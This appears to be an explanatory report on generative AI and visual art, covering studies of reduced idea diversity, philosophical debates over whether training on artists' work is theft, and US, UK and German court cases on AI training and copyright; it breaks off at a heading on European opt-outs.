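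In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets examined. The gap ranged from small (0.38 standard deviations) to enormous (5.5). Other ways of measuring diversity gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. The lower diversity is therefore well established for the models in those datasets, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, but the size of the gap varies too much for any single figure to be useful.

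D measures the average distance between ideas and ignores how many there are, so a hundred AI ideas that sit fairly close together may still include more distinct options than five human ideas that sit far apart. Zhou and Lee's results fit this, as the most novel subjects improved while the average declined. Designers who look through many images and reject most of them may benefit from the unusual ones, but those who take the first acceptable image will get the average.

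Experiments that let people work with AI for longer find less sameness. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two randomized trials in which people wrote with an AI program over an extended session. They moved steadily away from its first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) attributes the sameness of ideas to how people and software interact. In its first experiment, which asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, an AI that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas, while one that asked questions broadened it. In a second experiment, suggestions did not reduce diversity. The paper's conclusion that sameness is not an inherent limitation of the models goes too far, since the models in the five datasets produced similar ideas on their own. But the experiments do show that the way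 people use a model can offset much of this similarity. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes, so it is hard to tell whether someone should start the work, finish it or step in halfway.

Nearly all of this evidence is about text. The Midjourney experiment is the closest to what illustrators and designers do, and its participants' work showed clear signs of sameness.

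### "AI is just a tool"

Van der Maden and colleagues examine five slogans that they think stop design researchers from looking further: AI is unreliable, all generative AI infringes intellectual property, AI is just a tool, AI is bad for the environment, and AI is a race to the bottom. They drew on two workshops with 16 and 23 participants, interviews with five senior designers, and their own experience.

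To show how "just a tool" can mislead, they imagine a studio director who dismisses concerns about AI by comparing its adoption to switching from Photoshop to Figma, an interface design program. Months later, Midjourney's polished, highly detailed look has replaced the studio's distinctive style. The fixation that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues observed makes this scenario plausible.

Van der Maden and colleagues explain that every tool steers its user a little, as Photoshop's pen tool encourages precise outlines. But Photoshop mostly affects how designers work, while a generator also produces the shapes, colours and composition they work with. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that studios check which styles a generator favours, or fine-tune one on their own work.

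The philosopher Alice Helliwell, writing on Aesthetics for Birds, also advises against hastily calling AI a tool. She sees a vast difference between typing one prompt into DALL-E and selecting or making the pictures that train a model. The term fits Elcott and Trombley's work with the Parks photographs much better than it fits accepting the first picture from a one-line prompt.

*When Discourse Stalls* also has weaknesses. Its participants chose to take part, and its position, which it calls "critical optimism", favours hands-on use. It cites Zhou and Lee as well as Doshi and Hauser to support its advice that designers should document how they use AI, but neither study tested documentation. It is more persuasive about who gets consulted. At one workshop, researchers presented a museum exhibit of AI art that they had planned with visitors and digital specialists. They had left out artists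 because they expected resistance.

According to the essay, designers may choose not to use AI for some jobs, but avoiding it altogether prevents them from exploring deeper questions. This is unfair to some of the people who refuse to use AI. The illustrator in the Carnegie Mellon survey had already explored one of those questions, about Midjourney's training images, and stopped using Midjourney because of the answer.

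## Whether training on art without permission is wrong

Artists who call image generators theft are making a moral claim, and many people share their anger without being sure what anyone stole. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze tries to supply an argument for the claim. Goetze starts from what protesting artists have said, because they know the effects at first hand, and asks which version of their complaint holds up. The paper covers generators trained on scraped pictures, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Its argument is ethical, not legal, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

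### What "theft" might mean

A 2023 open letter from the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting asked publishers not to use AI illustration and called scraping "the greatest art heist in history". This is not literally true, because the artists still have their originals. Goetze treats the phrase as a figure of speech and says that anyone who rebuts it literally must be arguing in bad faith. That is too harsh, since a reader can sincerely take such a phrase literally and ask what is missing. Metaphors matter a good deal in these disputes, and the legal scholar Smit (2026) uses them in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* as a guide to the main copyright questions about AI.

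Plagiarism means claiming credit for someone else's work. Generators occasionally reproduce a training picture, but too rarely for copying to be the main complaint. Another kind of plagiarism is delegation, as when a student hands in a Midjourney picture for a digital painting assignment. This is wrong because it is deceptive, and it would not be deceptive if the assignment were to write a good prompt.

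Imitating an artist's style can harm the artist. Sarah Andersen, who draws a popular webcomic and is a plaintiff in the California lawsuit, once had to explain to angry readers that trolls had edited racist messages into her comics. Soon afterwards she learned that generators could imitate parts of her style. But human artists also imitate one another while they learn, and many people use a generator without imitating anyone. Goetze therefore concludes that style theft can't make every use of a generator wrong.

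The remaining possibility is that AI developers steal artists' labour. One digital artist compared them to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bread may be excellent, but the farmer gets nothing. Karl Marx accused capitalists of taking labour by paying workers less than their work is worth. Illustrators are in a different position because they don't work for Stability AI, and they own or license their tools. Goetze argues that the developers take illustrators' finished work.

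### The argument from labour

To explain why this is wrong, Goetze turns to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that property comes from labour. The argument has six premises:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for all to use mixes labour with them, and so comes to own the result.
3. Creative work is labour. Its materials are things that nobody owns, such as ideas, stories and techniques, and works in the public domain.
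4. Artists therefore own the pictures they make.
5. Nobody may use what another person owns to make a product without that person's permission.
6. Developers used artists' pictures to make generators without permission.

If all six claims are true, the developers had no right to use the pictures, however much work they put into building their models.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted the second premise. If somebody pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, the juice mixes with the water, but that person loses the juice and does not come to own the sea. Goetze sets this problem aside, assuming that someone can give a better account of mixing. This assumption does little to weaken the argument, because few people in this dispute deny that artists have some rights over their pictures.

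Others object to the third premise because they think property rewards unpleasant labour, whereas artists enjoy their work. Goetze replies that the right to property comes from owning oneself, whether or not the work is painful, and that anyone who knows an artist knows how much of the work is difficult and unpleasant. The objection would also weaken the claims of a farmer who likes farming. These replies are convincing.

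The fifth premise is much more doubtful, because owning something doesn't give a person control over every use of it. A homeowner can stop strangers from moving in but can't stop a passer-by from sketching the house. The grain example makes the premise look more plausible than it is, because baking with grain uses it up. To show that training is theft, Goetze has to show that an artist's ownership includes control over training, and Locke's link between labour and property doesn't establish that.

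### The artist still has the picture

Defenders of generators often point out that scraping takes nothing away from the artist. Goetze replies that theft need not deprive anyone of anything, and defines it as using something without the consent of a person who has a claim over it. This definition covers training only if the artist has a claim over that use, which the defenders deny.

*Big data justice* (Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues, 2020) answers the defenders without relying on ownership. It rejects the view that public data should be free because using it doesn't diminish it. It argues that free use promotes inequality because AI producers keep the profits, and that the people who contributed the information could not have anticipated that companies would train AI on it.

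Goetze uses another example from the same group: secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if the copy does a lot of good. This shows that one person can wrong another without taking anything from them. But notes are private, while illustrators put their pictures where anyone can see them. The example would be stronger if artists had a reason to treat a published picture as closed to some viewers.

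### Learning from other people's pictures

If using someone's work without permission is theft, an art student who studies a favourite illustrator's drawings seems to be a thief too. Goetze accepts that this would be absurd, and so has to explain why a developer's use is different. People in the AI industry think the two uses are not different. Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that anyone who can legally access information should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it. The article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if governments adopted this view.

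Some critics answer that machines don't really learn. In a new book, the information scholar Adam Moore writes that AI "imitates intelligence, understanding and thoughtfulness", as reported in *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026). Goetze avoids relying on differences between minds and machines, which seems wise, because even if a generator understands nothing, that doesn't explain why an artist has a complaint.

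*Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses two arguments by James McIntyre that would restrict machines but not people. In the first, artists have broad rights over their work, like those a patent gives an inventor, but a person's freedom of thought usually outweighs them. A machine has no freedom of thought to protect, so the artist's right would stand. McIntyre doubts that artists have such broad rights and prefers the second argument, which compares websites to galleries. A gallery can admit visitors but forbid cameras, and a website can likewise admit readers but forbid AI scrapers.

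Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the gallery instead of the artist. The objection is sound. Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and an illustrator who finds clients through Instagram has little power to refuse. A few famous artists could negotiate with a platform, but most could only leave.

Bozenhard instead proposes "inspirational responsibility", the responsibility creators have for how they use one another's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, blame a plagiarist, or ask a human artist for reasons. It makes no sense to treat a generator in these ways, and Bozenhard thinks trust and attribution among artists would suffer if people gave up the idea of such responsibility.

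The obvious reply is that developers are people who chose the training data. Bozenhard worries that responsibility would then be spread among too many developers, but it isn't hard to find out which company trained a commercial generator and ask it to justify its choice. Bozenhard identifies a difference between people and machines, but leaves open what property right could follow from inspirational responsibility, and so doesn't show what artists can demand.

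Atkinson (2025), in *Unfair Learning*, compares the human learner with the company rather than the machine. People who want to learn from a novel or a film usually have to pay for it. If learning excused a company's copying, it would excuse everyone's, and hardly anyone would need to buy copyrighted work. Atkinson adds that legislators wrote copyright law for people, who forget most of what they read and can't take in more than a couple of novels a day. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) also rejects the comparison with human learning, partly because AI works at "superhuman speed and scale", according to PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*.

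Atkinson's argument is stronger for books than for pictures. Most illustrators let anyone look at their portfolios for free, so a student who learns from them hasn't paid either. The two cases still differ in scale. A student who absorbs an illustrator's style becomes one more illustrator, who can draw only so many pictures in a week, while a company that trains on the same portfolio can offer the style to millions of users at once. But if the objection rests on scale, it is to the generator's effects, and a company that trained one and never released it would have done nothing wrong.

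### What artists expected when they posted

Goetze also distinguishes the student from the company with an argument that would apply even if nobody used the generator. It starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should never treat others merely as a means to their own ends. On this view, using artists' work without asking ignores their wishes and so fails to respect them. Karla Ortiz said of the scraped data, "That data is my artwork, that's my life."

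Artists seldom ask one another's permission, though, so a rule that always required it would put them in the wrong too. Goetze solves this with an idea from the ethics of privacy. People in each setting have expectations about who may do what with information, and others need to ask only when they go beyond them. Someone who shares family news on Facebook expects friends to read it but doesn't expect the company to use it for advertising. Artists who post pictures expect other artists to learn from them, and are generally happy about it. Until recently they didn't expect companies to use the pictures to build image generators, so the companies should have asked.

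This fits how some artists talk. One interviewee in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* called training without consent an "invasion of privacy", and fan artists' rule against tracing is another expectation of this kind. The argument is also the most persuasive part of Goetze's case, because it explains why it is wrong for a company to do what a student may do, whether or not anyone loses a job to the generator.

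Judging a new use of people's work by whether they already expected it seems to condemn too much. When the first search engines copied web pages in the 1990s, nobody had settled expectations about them either, so by this test their makers should apparently have asked every website. A defender of Goetze could answer that search engines send readers back to the page and that website owners soon had a way to keep them out. That is a good answer, but it replaces the original test with whether the people affected have reason to accept the new use. Generators still do badly on the new test, because they can compete with the artists whose work trained them and those artists often had no chance to refuse.

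Scholarship raises the same difficulty. An art historian might download 10,000 paintings from Instagram to study changing tastes in colour, a use few of the painters foresaw. The revised test would probably allow it, since the study doesn't compete with the paintings. Goetze goes further than many readers will, and suggests that even some AI systems that generate nothing may involve theft if developers trained them on creative work without permission.

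Collage is harder for Goetze to allow. A collage contains actual pieces of other people's pictures, which a generated image usually does not, so the argument from labour counts more clearly against collage than against Midjourney. Yet one of Goetze's reasons for rejecting the lawsuit's claim that generators make collages is that it would make ordinary collage impermissible. Shared expectations could excuse collage, but only among artists who accept it. Some communities embrace reused material and others object, so whether a collage is theft would vary between them. That isn't absurd, but the answer would then depend on each community's customs and have little to do with Locke's account of labour.

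Anyone who posts a picture today probably knows that a company may scrape it. Knowing this doesn't mean accepting it, just as buying a bicycle lock doesn't mean accepting bicycle theft. But the argument that artists could not have foreseen this use of their work is stronger for pictures they posted before 2022 than for later ones.

The objection that artists didn't consent applies least well to people who gave permission for wide reuse. Some artists hoped that Creative Commons, the organisation behind a popular set of free licences, would declare AI training incompatible with them, but it didn't. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, argues that no licence can forbid every use that later dismays an author while keeping the benefits of open access. That is a fair answer to artists who chose a free licence, but not to the many illustrators who posted a portfolio and gave no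 one permission to reuse it.

### Unfair shares and the colonial comparison

Goetze also objects to how generators distribute gains and losses. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze admits that the rule doesn't apply directly, since training on a picture doesn't use it up, but extends its spirit to opportunities. The philosopher John Rawls held that income, opportunity and the conditions for self-respect should be equal unless inequality benefits the people who have least. Generators threaten the incomes of artists, many of whom are poorly paid, while the gains go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goetze thinks repeatedly disregarding artists' wishes also damages their self-respect.

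Even if artists have lost a lot of income, it doesn't follow from Rawls that generators are unjust. Rawls meant his principles to apply to a society's main institutions taken together, including its taxes and public services, and not to a single trade. Some of the people who benefit from cheap pictures could also never have paid an illustrator. Goetze must also claim that society hasn't compensated the artists who lost income. That is plausible at present, but a different government could compensate them without any change to the generators.

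Goetze then compares AI companies with colonial powers. Following the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, the paper describes a "conquest pattern", in which a powerful group takes a resource, claims a right to it and keeps the profits, while endangering the people who had it before. Zuboff finds the pattern in the Spanish conquest of Central America and in Google's use of data.

Colonial conquest did some of its worst harm by taking people's land, but artists still have their pictures after a company trains on them, so the comparison between the two fails there. Nor does the comparison give an independent reason to call training theft, because a company that takes a resource it has every right to use isn't acting like a conqueror. Someone must first show that the company lacked that right. The comparison does draw attention to power. Goetze notes that low-paid workers in East Asia do much of the world's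 animation and game art, and they are poorly placed to resist.

Exploitation may be easier to prove in the case of workers who help refine AI models. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (Sticker, 2026) cites reports that workers in Nigeria and Kenya have had to look at traumatic material to do this, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. Those workers did sell their labour to the industry, so a complaint about how it treated them needs no new theory of property.

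### Copyright and style

Another worry is that the theft argument would harm the artists it is meant to help if lawmakers acted on it. The philosopher Silk (2025) points out in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art* that copyright doesn't cover style. The video game *Cuphead* borrows openly from early Disney cartoons without infringing Disney's rights, and Ed Sheeran defeated a lawsuit because nobody can own a chord progression. Any one training picture has only a tiny effect on what a generator makes. Silk thinks artists often have a free-rider complaint, because developers benefit from their work without paying and threaten their livelihoods. Calling this theft could lead lawmakers to extend copyright so far that it suppresses art.

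If using a picture without permission is wrong, spreading the wrong across millions of people doesn't excuse it, even if the effect on each person is tiny. A bank employee who took one cent from each of 600 million accounts would have $6 million, and no customer would notice the loss. Silk's point about tiny effects still weakens anyone's claim that a generated image copies their particular drawing.

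The warning about style is more serious, but it doesn't apply directly to Goetze's complaint, which is about training. Lawmakers could restrict training without restricting style. The law article *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025) proposes a new right that would apply to AI training on a copyright holder's work.

But a narrow right would not protect artists from imitation. Ren and colleagues showed that a generator can pick up a style from a few dozen pictures, so a company could pay a skilled imitator to paint those pictures and then train on them with the imitator's consent. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to give artists rights over style itself, and an illustrator who had learned by imitating a favourite artist could then face a lawsuit. Supporters of the theft argument therefore have to choose between the two rights. The narrow one is better, but it would disappoint many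 of the angriest artists.

*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) warns artists against relying on copyright at all. It rejects the assumptions that anything of value must belong to someone and that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself. It predicts that stronger copyright would satisfy a few powerful rights holders and harm the more vulnerable people who are drawn to it. EFF, a digital-rights group, similarly argues that established companies have used copyright to block new tools, and cites a US Federal Trade Commission warning that a handful of firms controlling AI training data could distort competition. These arguments are about remedies, so an artist could accept them all and still think that AI companies had acted wrongly.

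### Property owners and workers

*Artisanal Intelligence* (Clarissou, 2023), a Marxist essay, criticizes the argument that training on art without permission is theft. It distinguishes artists who sell their own products, such as freelancers taking commissions, from artists who work for wages in film, animation and games. Freelancers own what they make at least until they sell it, while employers usually own what wage workers make. According to Clarissou, people who talk about stolen art are defending the position of small owners and presenting it as the interest of all artists.

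Clarissou also criticises the allies this argument attracts. One campaign to protect artists from AI joined forces with the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney, Netflix, Getty and Adobe. Such companies already use copyright against fan art, and their lawyers can outlast any illustrator who sues them. Clarissou would rather artists joined unions and demanded job guarantees, training and a say in how employers use new tools.

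For salaried artists, this is a strong criticism. If every AI company had to license its training pictures, a film studio could still sell its archive of concept art, keep the money and use the resulting generator to cut its art department. Nothing would have been stolen, but the artists would be no better off than if the AI company had used their work without permission.

The criticism is less persuasive for freelancers. Clarissou points out that some of them work for big clients who are effectively their employers, and those artists might organise. But an illustrator with forty small clients has nobody obvious to strike against and may have little protection apart from copyright. Small owners can also be wronged, just as a shopkeeper can be robbed.

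Clarissou denies that the companies took anything in the classical sense, because online pictures can be copied without limit. He looks forward to a world in which "your work being copied doesn't rob you of your income". Much of the argument would go away in that world, but for now artists still have to earn a living.

### Three complaints that need separating

People who object to training without permission often make three different claims at once. They say that training wrongs the artist even if it does no harm, that it takes away the artist's livelihood, and that companies keep gains they ought to share. Woodbridge and O'Hare divide creators' complaints into arguments about consent, attribution and economics, but their economic category combines lost work with the transfer of wealth to technology companies. Either can happen without the other. A company might make a fortune from artists'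 pictures without any artist losing a commission, or ruin an illustrator's business while losing money itself.

The claim that training wrongs artists without harming them rests on consent. A retired painter who doesn't want to sell anything loses no money when her old pictures go into a training set, and users may never type her name. If she has a complaint, it is that somebody used her work for a purpose she never agreed to and might have refused. Goetze's argument about expectations supports her, but its difficulties with search engines and scholarship suggest that the wrong is modest when the use does her no harm.

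The claim that generators hurt artists' livelihoods doesn't depend on how the generators were trained, since a fully licensed one could take commissions too. Artists who make this claim are objecting to competition from a machine, as workers in many other trades have done. They may well deserve help, but it is hard to see why they deserve more than translators or typesetters do.

Sticker offers a reason to treat the two claims together in some cases. For Kant it is wrong to use people merely as a means, but it can be good for people to be useful to others on their own terms, for instance by earning a living in work they have chosen. New technology has eliminated many occupations, and that was not always bad. Sticker suggests that losing an occupation may be worse when an earlier injustice made the loss possible, such as a company infringing the copyright of the workers it displaces. An illustrator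 who loses commissions to a generator trained on her own scraped portfolio would then have a stronger complaint than one who loses them to a generator trained on photographs. This is plausible, but only if the training was itself wrong, so it adds to the consent argument and can't replace it.

One objection to sharing the gains is that people often benefit from one another's work without owing anything. A café beside a popular museum profits from the museum's visitors but doesn't have to pay the museum. Two proposals don't assume that artists own everything their pictures make possible. Spiekermann and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on data use, which would reduce inequality whether or not the money went to artists. *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) draws on the law of unjust enrichment, which can require people to give up gains made at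 someone else's expense, sometimes even if they did nothing wrong.

Full licensing would affect the three complaints differently.

| Complaint | Does it stand if no artist loses income? | Does it stand if companies license every training picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Training without permission wrongs the artist | Yes | No, provided the artist personally agreed |
| Generators take artists' livelihoods | No | Yes |
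| Companies keep gains they should share | Yes | Only if the payment is unfair |

Personal agreement matters because a company can license a picture without asking the person who made it. The studio that sells its concept artists' drawings has the legal right to do so, and Adobe relied on its existing terms with stock contributors. In both cases the company has a licence, but the artist never made a separate decision about AI. Because the artist did sign something, the consent complaint is weaker than it is against scraping, but licensing hasn't removed it.

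Paying artists would answer the complaint that they don't share in the gains, but people could still dispute the amount. An illustrator who received a few dollars a year from a company that earned billions could reasonably say it had paid too little for her permission. Goetze thinks that royalties would leave the unfair distribution of opportunities in place, because a generator would still work faster and on a larger scale than any artist. That is right, but it is a reason to doubt generators in general, including ones nobody could accuse of theft.

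## What courts and lawmakers have decided about training on art

No American court has yet decided whether a company may train an image generator on artists' pictures without permission. Judges have ruled on AI trained on books and on summaries of court cases, and a British judge has ruled on one narrow part of the question about pictures. The artists' lawsuit began in January 2023, and its main hearing is still nearly ten months away.

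Copyright is a right to control copying, so each case depends on finding a copy. Companies make copies when they download pictures for training. A finished model might also count as a copy if it still contains the pictures in some form, and so might a generated image that closely matches someone's work. A court could rule for a company on its model but against it on its downloads.

### The artists' lawsuit

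The class action that Karla Ortiz and other artists brought, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is named after the webcomic artist Sarah Andersen. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim except one, that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying pictures to train Stable Diffusion. He let the artists rewrite the dismissed claims. They added seven plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they accuse of helping to train and distribute Stable Diffusion.

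The artists' second attempt did better. In the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Orrick allowed a claim that Stability AI had induced other people to infringe by giving the model away. The artists cited the chief executive's claim that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Orrick found it plausible that the company had designed the model to make infringement easy. He left open whether near-copies are a glitch, as Stability AI contends.

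The chief executive's remark can't be literally true, because the model is far too small to hold all its training pictures. But the 2023 study *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found about a hundred near-copies. A claim that depends on stored copies might therefore succeed for a few pictures that were repeated many times in the training data and fail for most illustrators' work. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, Orrick also found it plausible that the model is itself an infringing copy. He will revisit that question at summary judgment.

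Orrick rejected the argument that Stability AI's software licence gave false information about who owned the artists' pictures, since no reader would think the licence covered them. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reports that Orrick also dismissed the unjust enrichment claims because federal copyright law displaces them, but let the artists amend them. The dismissal is an obstacle for those who, like Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, hope to use unjust enrichment law to make AI companies share their gains.

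Copyright claims remain against all four companies, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, over its use of artists' names and the recognisable look of their work.

The artists' case has survived so far, but they still have to prove their allegations. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal wrong, so surviving one doesn't mean that the artists are winning. An earlier timetable had the trial starting in September 2026. On 28 September 2026 Orrick gave the artists more time, over Stability AI's opposition, and set the hearing on class certification and summary judgment for 29 September 2027. He set no trial date, but wrote that he did "not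 expect to grant any further continuances."

Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. At class certification, the judge will decide whether ten artists can sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Two of the groups they seek damages for include only people who registered their copyrights, so an illustrator who never registered might get little even if the artists win.

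### Getty Images in London

Getty Images, the stock photography company, sued Stability AI in Britain and lost most of its case in November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty had withdrawn its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty also dropped its complaint about certain generated images after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them.

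That left a rule against importing an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the rule could cover something intangible, such as software, but held that Stable Diffusion was not a copy. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she wrote that the model's weights, or parameters, "do not store an infringing copy". She described them as the product of patterns learned in training.

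A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the German judges had evidence that the models had memorized particular lyrics, while Getty wanted Smith to treat the whole model as a copy however little it had memorized.

Getty did win a small victory on trademarks, because a handful of generated images carried its watermarks or those of its subsidiary iStock (Law360, *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case*, 2025). Smith refused to let Stability AI appeal the trademark finding but allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The law firm Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending.

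TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a legal blogger's commentary, finds the result ironic because British law, which gives AI developers less freedom to copy than some other countries' law, encourages them to train abroad, and British courts can't hear claims about training done there. Getty is also suing in California over more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a judge there let most of its claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

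### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney

The Hollywood studios suing Midjourney have focused mainly on the images it produces. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed a few months later, and the court joined the cases. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains that the studios object to users being able to get convincing pictures of characters and settings from *Star Wars*, Marvel films and other franchises.

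Studios have an advantage here over most illustrators because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as each picture of it. A new drawing of Darth Vader can infringe even if it doesn't match a frame from any film. An illustrator who draws landscapes or editorial portraits may have no distinctive character to protect.

Midjourney says it learns patterns and techniques, as any artist does, and can't police tens of millions of users. It has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for what those users make. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision, involving the internet provider Cox, that limited when a company is liable for its customers' copying. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

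The same issue could affect Andersen's case, because Orrick allowed the inducement claim before the Supreme Court ruled. The artists can respond that Stability AI intended the infringement, as they allege, but they will need evidence of that intent.

The studios may soon know much more about how Midjourney trained its models. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a 29 September 2026 order requiring Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos, with captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Someone at the company must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. Midjourney has meanwhile tried to make the studios disclose how they use AI. A judge refused to order this in June, and Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) reports that the company asked for a review.

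A victory for the studios might not help other artists much. If the court ruled only on the generated images, Midjourney could block requests for famous characters and keep training on everyone else's pictures. A ruling against the training itself would affect many more artists, but Midjourney would argue that the training is fair use.

### Fair use and a flood of competing work

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, meaning those that serve a new purpose. The judges in the book cases disagreed about the fourth factor, market effect.

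In June 2025, two judges in the same federal court ruled within days of each other on language models trained on books, and both thought the training was transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. The authors had complained that the model would produce a flood of competing books, and he compared this to complaining that schoolchildren learn to write well. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* recounts that he left Anthropic's use of pirated copies to a jury. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

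In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model lets one person produce countless competing books. He thought those books could harm the market for the originals even if they copied nothing, an effect known as market dilution. But the thirteen authors who sued offered no meaningful evidence of it, and Meta won. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the ruling covers only those authors and that Chhabria expected unlicensed training to be illegal in many circumstances.

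The argument for counting dilution is that the statute covers the effect of the copying on the market and does not require the damage to come from copies. The argument against is that copyright has never protected authors from rivals who copy nothing. A company can add that AI-generated work would have flooded the market even if it had left any one plaintiff's work out of training, but this reply is weakened because judges also consider what would happen if the same kind of copying became widespread.

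Illustrators may be better placed than novelists to prove dilution. Someone who needs a poster can use a generated one instead of commissioning an illustrator, while a reader who loves a particular novelist is less likely to accept a substitute. Illustrators would still need evidence that generators cost them sales, which the writers who sued in *Kadrey* lacked.

A 2023 Supreme Court decision may also help artists. The Court ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine for a story about Prince, which was much the same purpose the photograph served. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that this decision undermines the fair use rulings that AI companies cite. An AI company can answer that it copied the pictures to build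 a model, not to illustrate anything. The outcome may depend on whether a court looks only at training or also at what customers do with the generator.

The first federal appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled for the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions, to build a rival legal search tool. The case is a poor guide to image generators because, as Jahner (2026) noted before the ruling in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's tool was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the judges saw nothing unusual in the dispute.

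PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two image companies, Midjourney and Runway, asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in a New York text case brought by authors and news publishers. Fair use is among the questions in the pending motions.

### Why copyright does not protect style

American copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not ideas, methods or concepts. A style is mostly a set of methods, such as drawing thick outlines, limiting the palette or using a low viewpoint, so anyone may adopt it.

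A lawsuit by EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, shows how companies use this rule. EVOX is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and others over about 104,000 of its photographs that it says were in the LAION collections. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the three companies' motions, filed on 12 October 2026. Stability AI argues that EVOX's complaint about generated images is an attempt to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has not ruled, and a hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

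That argument seems strong, because many car photographers use a white background, and a picture of another car shot the same way copies only that convention. Copyright does protect a photographer's choices of angle and light in a particular photograph, so a generated image that reproduced a whole EVOX picture could infringe. The argument also doesn't answer EVOX's separate complaint that the companies copied its photographs for training. Against that complaint, Stability AI relies on fair use and on the three-year limit for bringing a claim. Stable Diffusion was public by October 2022, and EVOX sued in July 2026. If the court agrees about the time limit, illustrators who haven't sued may also be too late, although a pending class action usually pauses the limit for people it would cover.

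An artist's style can still count toward infringement when it is copied along with specific details. In 1987 a New York judge found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view from Manhattan. The judge called style one ingredient of expression, but the poster also repeated Steinberg's layout, lettering and individual buildings. Plaintiffs who can't show that kind of overlap tend to lose. In July 2026 another New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the claim failed because he had not shown substantial similarity.

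Market dilution could give an artist's style some indirect protection. An illustrator can't sue over a generated picture that merely resembles her work, but under Chhabria's reasoning, thousands of such pictures could weaken a company's claim that its training was fair use.

### Opt-outs and transparency in Europe

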